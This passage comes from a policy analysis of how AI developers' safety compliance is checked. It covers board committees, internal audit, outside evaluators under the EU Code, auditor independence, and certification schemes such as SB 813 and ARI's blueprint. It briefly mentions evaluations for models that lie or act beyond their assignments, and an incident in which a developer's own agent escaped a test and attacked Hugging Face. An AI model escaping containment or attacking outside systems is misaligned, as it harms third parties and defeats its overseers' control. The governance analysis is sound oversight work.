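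Founder control is harder to deal with. Mark Zuckerberg is both chairman and chief executive of Meta. The UK Code advises against combining the two roles, but a British company could do so if it published an explanation. American stock exchanges go further and exempt companies from having a majority of independent directors if one person or group holds more than half the votes. Even at these companies, the audit committee must be independent.

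A safety committee should have the same protection, but its members' independence when appointed is not enough if the founder can replace them at the next election. The rule for bank risk officers would partly solve this problem. A company that removed a member of its safety committee would have to announce the removal and explain its reasons to the regulator. The founder could still remove members, but the regulator would know to look closely at the company's next release.

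## How compliance is checked inside and outside the company

Board committees and regulators can't inspect every safeguard themselves, so they rely on assurance from people who are not responsible for the work.

### From the engineers to the regulator

If a developer's safety framework states that no agent in its hacking tests can reach the open internet, up to five groups may help check that claim. The engineers who run the test environments see the network logs and alerts, and every later check depends on their records. A separate internal team then tests the controls, for example by trying to get out of some of the environments. An outside auditor repeats part of this work and gives an opinion. The board committee reads the internal team's and the auditor's reports and decides what managers must fix. Finally, a regulator may receive some of the results and ask for more.

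| Who | Receives | Produces | How the check can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers who run the controls | Logs and alerts | Records, and the claim that the controls work | They dismiss a warning or never log the traffic |
| Internal audit | Records, policies and access to systems | A report to the board committee | Managers control its budget or soften its findings |
| Outside evaluator or auditor | Mostly what the company agrees to share | Test results or an opinion | The scope is narrow, or access comes too late |
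| Board committee | Reports from inside and outside | Orders to managers | It sees only summaries, or doesn't confirm the repair |
| Regulator | What the law makes the company send | Questions, orders and fines | The law gives it too little, or it lacks experts |

Later checks can all miss an early mistake. For example, an auditor who reviewed only unresolved warnings would probably have missed the one that OpenAI's staff set aside in June 2026, before the Hugging Face attack.

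Even careful auditors miss problems, because they usually check only a sample. If 20 of a developer's 1,000 test environments are flawed and an auditor picks 50 at random, there is about a 35% chance that all 50 are sound. Checking 150 reduces this chance to about 4%.

Some codes leave out some of the checks on compliance. Under the White House Accord, the board committee is the last check. California's SB 53 lets the Attorney General sue but requires no audit, while Illinois will require one every year from 2028. Under the EU Code, the AI Office receives a detailed report on each model, and outsiders must usually have tested the model first.

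### Testing a model and auditing a company

An audit of adherence checks whether a company did what it promised in its framework, while most evaluations examine a model, though people often use "evaluation" and "audit" interchangeably. In a typical evaluation, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), researchers give the model questions or scenarios and analyse its responses. They want to know what it can do, or whether it lies or does things nobody assigned to it.

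A developer might promise extra safeguards for any model that gives novices real help in making a pathogen. An evaluator can discover that a new model gives such help, but only an auditor who looks inside the company can discover that staff never switched the safeguards on. The auditor can also discover that the company skipped the evaluation. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, the August 2026 blueprint from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), therefore calls for both evaluations and audits.

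Following a weak framework is not enough, so *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) separates compliance reviews, which check whether a company follows its framework, from adequacy reviews, which judge whether the framework and its implementation are good enough for the risks.

The Accord's wording leans towards compliance. In the text that The Western Journal reproduced, outside auditors assess whether the controls "are operating as intended", and the company decides how they are meant to operate. If a developer intended its monitoring to cover 1% of conversations, an auditor could confirm that it did without assessing whether 1% was enough.

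A company can do all the evaluations it promised and still not know how its agents will behave after release. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control, told NPR that it was very hard to ensure that results meant much outside the specific settings of the test. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluations at Stanford, said that they become less accurate as their scope widens from a model to a system and then to several agents.

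### Outside evaluators under the EU Code

Appendix 3.5 of the EU Code's safety chapter (Future of Life Institute copy) requires signatories to have independent outside evaluators assess their models, in addition to running their own tests. The evaluators must know the risk in question, have experience of testing models and handle information securely. They must not depend on the company financially or operationally, and the company must not control their conclusions. The Code does not prohibit fees, but a laboratory that earned 80% of its income from one developer would struggle to meet the requirement of financial independence.

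The company must give evaluators adequate access, which can include the model's written reasoning and a version with the fewest safeguards. Evaluators also need computing power and time, and the Code suggests at least 20 business days for most tests. The company may not store or analyse their inputs or the model's answers without the evaluators' permission, which makes it harder to train a model to pass the tests.

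A signatory can do without outside evaluators in two situations:

- **The model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one.** It must score no higher on tests of general and dangerous abilities, apart from negligible differences. It must also create no materially different way for the harm to happen, and the company must know of no change that would materially increase the risk.
- **The company could not find anyone qualified.** It must have searched early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days. It then has to allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

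Neither exception applies just because a developer is short of time. A model that advances the frontier will rarely count as similarly safe, at least for the risks where its abilities have grown. However, the earlier model it is compared with may predate the Code, so outsiders may never have tested it. The exception for a failed search is easier to abuse, because a company could offer terms that no good laboratory would accept.

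Measure 7.4 requires signatories to give the AI Office any available reports from their outside evaluators, as far as confidentiality allows, and to explain why they chose those evaluators. They must also describe the access they gave the evaluators, or have the evaluators describe it to the AI Office directly. The second option is better because the evaluators know what they asked for and didn't get. A signatory that used no outside evaluators must show which exception applied.

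The word "available" leaves a gap, because the Code doesn't expressly oblige evaluators to write a report. A company that chose to receive unfavorable findings only orally would still have to disclose all the relevant test results, but the AI Office might never learn how the evaluators interpreted them.

Outside testing continues after release. Signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model and may not retaliate against those who follow certain rules. Signatories can normally delay publication of the findings by no more than 30 business days.

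These duties concern models, and the Code does not require an outside audit of whether a signatory follows its own framework. The company assesses this itself at least once a year, and the safe harbour on responsibilities calls for external assurance only "as appropriate".

### The case for an internal audit function

Jonas Schuett's *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function* (2023) makes the main case for a permanent team of internal auditors, employees who assess whether a company's risk management works. They are independent of senior managers and report directly to the board, usually through its audit committee.

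Schuett argued that frontier developers need an internal audit function because dangerous abilities can appear in a model unnoticed, and because developers did not seem to follow established practice in managing risk. Internal auditors could find procedures that don't work, such as a safety test that staff always run too late to affect the release. They could also give directors a more accurate picture of the risks than managers do, and serve as a contact point for whistleblowers.

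He acknowledged that internal audit slows a company down, that senior managers can gain control of it, and that it only helps if the auditors can recognise a bad practice. The last limitation is serious for AI. Someone trained to check accounts can confirm that a test took place, but probably can't tell whether the testers got the model to perform as well as it can.

Internal auditors are at the company all year, so they can attend meetings, read drafts and re-examine warnings that engineers dismissed. An outside auditor who visits for a month sees much less but has more credibility with the public, so the two are more useful together than either is alone.

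Stelling and colleagues found internal audit almost entirely absent from companies' safety frameworks. Google DeepMind mentioned governance reviews without saying who would carry them out, and xAI promised to review its own adherence regularly but did not promise an independent review. Both companies scored 10% on this criterion.

The Accord does not clearly fill the gap. Its internal team must ensure that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems, so the same people could repair a control and then report that it works. The clause on the board committee mentions "internal and external auditors", but no other clause requires an internal audit function. A company could avoid having people check their own repairs by assigning testing and repairs to separate groups.

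### Who chooses, who pays and who reads the report

Under the Accord, a company chooses and pays its own auditor, and only its board committee has to receive the report. An auditor that wants its contract renewed has a reason to be lenient, and nobody outside the company can see whether it was lenient.

The Cato Institute, which favours this freedom of choice, argued that audits would help courts distinguish a reckless company from one that had a true accident. This would be useful, but only if the records still exist when a lawsuit begins. Cato also pointed out that the Accord doesn't settle whether a good audit protects a company from government action.

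Anthropic's first embedded evaluator, an outsider who works inside the company, illustrates the problem of commercial ties. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture and will pay for the work directly. Evaluators are to have access comparable to an employee's, so they can watch training and talk to staff. But Anthropic and Accenture have run a joint business group since announcing a partnership in December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess.

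An evaluator with a larger business relationship to protect has an obvious reason to soften bad news, though Accenture may well do good work. Anthropic has acknowledged that standards for access, reporting and funding are not settled, and it is discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money.

An evaluator that refuses payment can still depend on the developers it reviews. METR, the research group that reviewed Anthropic's risk report, is funded by donations and takes no fees, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, outside research group says* (2026). But it accepts free access to companies' models, which it needs for its research, and a developer that disliked its findings could withdraw that access.

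In June 2026 Anthropic proposed legal rules on some of these points, which are reproduced in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). Evaluators would have no financial interest in the developer. They would see the unredacted risk report, use the developer's most capable models and get reasonable answers to their questions. They would publish a review stating whether the redactions were appropriate and whether they disagreed with any key claim. They would have to protect confidential information but could otherwise generally publish what they liked, including criticism of the developer's conduct during the review. The Accord, which Anthropic signed three months later, includes none of these rules.

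### What financial auditing can offer

Auditors of company accounts have the same conflict of interest. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work. After Enron collapsed, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act introduced several remedies:

- The board's audit committee hires the auditor and sets its fee, so managers can't.
- The auditor may not sell most kinds of consulting to a company whose accounts it audits.
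- The partner in charge must hand over to someone else after five years.
- A public body, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, inspects the auditors' work.

An AI code could adopt all four. A similar ban on other business would probably have ruled out Accenture unless it gave up its joint group with Anthropic.

These rules still let a company choose and pay its auditor, and the results are mixed. In 2023 the board's inspectors found that auditors lacked sufficient evidence for their opinions in 46% of the audits inspected. The inspectors pick some audits because they look risky, so the figure for all audits is probably lower.

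Evidence from India supports a bolder remedy, which is to stop companies from choosing and paying their own auditors. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan described a two-year experiment in Gujarat in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Factories there normally hired their own pollution auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories reduced their pollution.

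For AI, the method should work best for facts that a second auditor can check, such as who copied a model's weights, and less well for judgements about whether a model is safe.

Two California laws that Governor Newsom signed on September 9, 2026 create a compulsory register of AI auditors and a voluntary higher grade, called an independent verification organisation. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026) explains that from 2029 only registered auditors may check AI controls that state law requires. They may not assess their own earlier work or assign anyone who was responsible for the subject of the audit at the client within the previous 12 months. Each report must state the audit's limitations and whether the company followed its internal safety standards.

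Neither law requires a developer to have an audit, despite the CBS News headline *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. The higher grade of assessment comes from SB 813 (final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026). It lets a verification organisation accept payment at market rates from the company it assesses, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. This prevents a company from paying directly for a favourable result, but the auditor may still favour the company in the hope of being hired again.

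In a later order, Newsom asked for advice by November 16 on going further by placing verification organisations inside frontier developers to verify the companies' safety frameworks and risk assessments.

### What outside reviews have found

Several outsiders published reviews of developers in 2025 and 2026, but the best-known reviews did not audit compliance. Most relied heavily on what the companies had written.

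Google DeepMind scored twice as high as Meta in October 2024, but Meta had overtaken it when SaferAI scored companies' frameworks in July 2025, according to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025). DeepMind objected that the review did not take all of the company's safety work into account. This is a fair criticism of any review based on documents, though a company can address it by publishing more.

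The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for strict AI rules, gave no company a grade above C+ in its July 2026 index. It found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened earlier commitments, according to WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026). The grades depend on the institute's own standards, but readers can check whether commitments were weakened by comparing old and new documents.

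METR had much better access for its November 2026 study of Anthropic. According to Boston 25 News, METR analysed internal data over about 11 weeks and compared Anthropic's public August risk report with a private version. It concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". Nobody could have established this from public documents, so the study is good evidence for giving outsiders internal access. But Anthropic's redactions limited how much detail METR could publish. McCandlish said that what drove the speedup was commercially sensitive and that revealing it could help others go faster.

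METR and Redwood Research also documented the Hugging Face attack, and by early October METR was investigating the incidents at Anthropic. Investigators can trace a failure through transcripts, interviews and training conditions, but they start after the harm has occurred.

Some companies have promised audits of whether they follow their own safety frameworks. In the SaferAI study that Stelling and colleagues published in December 2025, the Emirati company G42 scored highest on external review, at 90%, for committing to annual audits of compliance with its framework. Anthropic scored 75% for promising a review about once a year, but it limited the review to procedure and excluded "substantive outcomes", so reviewers could confirm that staff had completed every step without judging whether the safeguards worked. OpenAI scored 50% because it promised outside checks of its security and safeguards,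 but not of its adherence to its framework. Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI scored 10% each.

### Certification in return for protection from lawsuits

Companies might accept stricter checks if they got something in return. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that a government commission license several private bodies to write safety standards and certify developers that choose to join. A certified developer would be audited every year and would be protected from tort lawsuits seeking damages for harm caused by customers' misuse of its model.

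For example, if a criminal used a certified model to shut down a hospital's computers, the hospital could sue the developer only if the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. If the developer's own agent escaped from a test and did the same damage, the hospital could sue as usual. The protection would therefore not have covered OpenAI for the Hugging Face attack.

Ball argued that courts are a poor place to write safety standards for a technology with so many uses. Judges and juries have no special expertise, the cases reach them in random order, and roughly half the money in such lawsuits goes to lawyers and other costs. He also noted that victims of telephone fraud can't sue the phone company. The comparison is imperfect because a phone line doesn't help a caller plan the fraud, whereas a model might.

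Certifiers might compete by being lenient, since developers could choose whichever one required the least of them, much as banks before the 2008 financial crisis could take a mortgage product to the agency that would rate it most generously. Under Ball's proposal, the commission could revoke the licence of a certifier it finds negligent, and every developer that certifier covers would lose its protection. This would give careful developers a reason to avoid certifiers known to be lax. The commission would also audit and relicense certifiers regularly.

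The threat of losing a licence deters certifiers less than it seems to. Suppose lax certification raises the chance of a disaster from 0.1% to 0.5% a year. A lax certifier would still have about a 95% chance of going ten years without a disaster, so the commission would have to catch bad work before it caused harm. The commission might also hesitate to revoke a licence. With only a handful of frontier developers, one certifier could easily cover half of them, and they would all lose their certifier at once. American prosecutors faced a similar difficulty in 2005, when they settled with the accounting firm KPMG over illegal tax shelters instead of putting it on trial. Arthur Andersen's collapse had already left only four large accounting firms.

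Ball's answer to the concern that certifiers would be too lenient could still work if the commission had enough expert staff to repeat some of the certifiers' tests and could fine a certifier without closing it. To limit the effects of leniency, he also suggested giving certified developers full protection only below a certain level of harm, such as $500 million in property damage. Above that level, the law could presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care but let victims prove otherwise, or it could remove the protection entirely.

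California considered a related bargain but enacted a much weaker one. Fathom, an organisation where Ball was a fellow, sponsored SB 813. An early version might have protected certified developers in civil cases, according to LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813*. Under the final law, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. A developer can show the audit to a jury, and the victim can argue that it was poor. This gives developers less reason to seek an audit, but victims keep their right to sue.

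### Government examiners as the main check

ARI's blueprint assumes that no healthy market for private verification exists yet and that one may never develop. Government examiners would therefore check every covered developer from the outset. Some would test models, while a standing team would examine each company's practices, as the Federal Reserve does with the largest banks. Whistleblower reports and safety incidents could also trigger an examination.

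Private verifiers could take over some of the compliance work in each area of risk once the government had certified enough of them as competent in that area. At first, the government and a verifier chosen by the developer would both examine the company. Later, the developer would choose one verifier and the government would assign another. A large difference between their findings would prompt a review, so a lenient verifier would risk being caught even if no disaster occurred. The government would always conduct some of the examinations itself, and would always decide for itself whether a framework meets the federal minimum standards.

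Much of the blueprint comes from financial auditing. Developers would pay fees into a fund that the regulator runs. No verifier could earn more than a set share of its revenue from one developer, and verifiers would rotate. They would also be open to lawsuits for negligence once the system relied on their work.

| | Ball's proposal | California's SB 813 | ARI's blueprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must a developer undergo checks? | No | No | Yes |
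| Who checks? | A private body that the developer chooses | An auditor that the developer chooses | Government examiners, later with private verifiers |
| Who decides what is adequate? | The private body | The state helps identify standards for auditors | The government |
| Effect on lawsuits | Protection from most claims over customers' misuse | The court may consider the audit | No protection |
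| Main defence against leniency | All of a lax certifier's clients lose protection | The state can withdraw a verifier's designation | A second examination and payment through a fund |

ARI's design deals with leniency better than Ball's because it can expose a bad examination before anyone gets hurt, but it needs far more from the government. With five developers and the blueprint's five areas of risk, officials would have to complete 25 sets of examinations in each cycle before any private verifier could help. ARI expects the volume of work to be a bigger constraint than expertise, but the European AI Office's staffing difficulties suggest expertise could be scarce too. The blueprint also restricts how staff move between examiners and developers, which would protect the examiners' independence but make hiring harder, because many of the people who understand frontier models best work for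 the developers.
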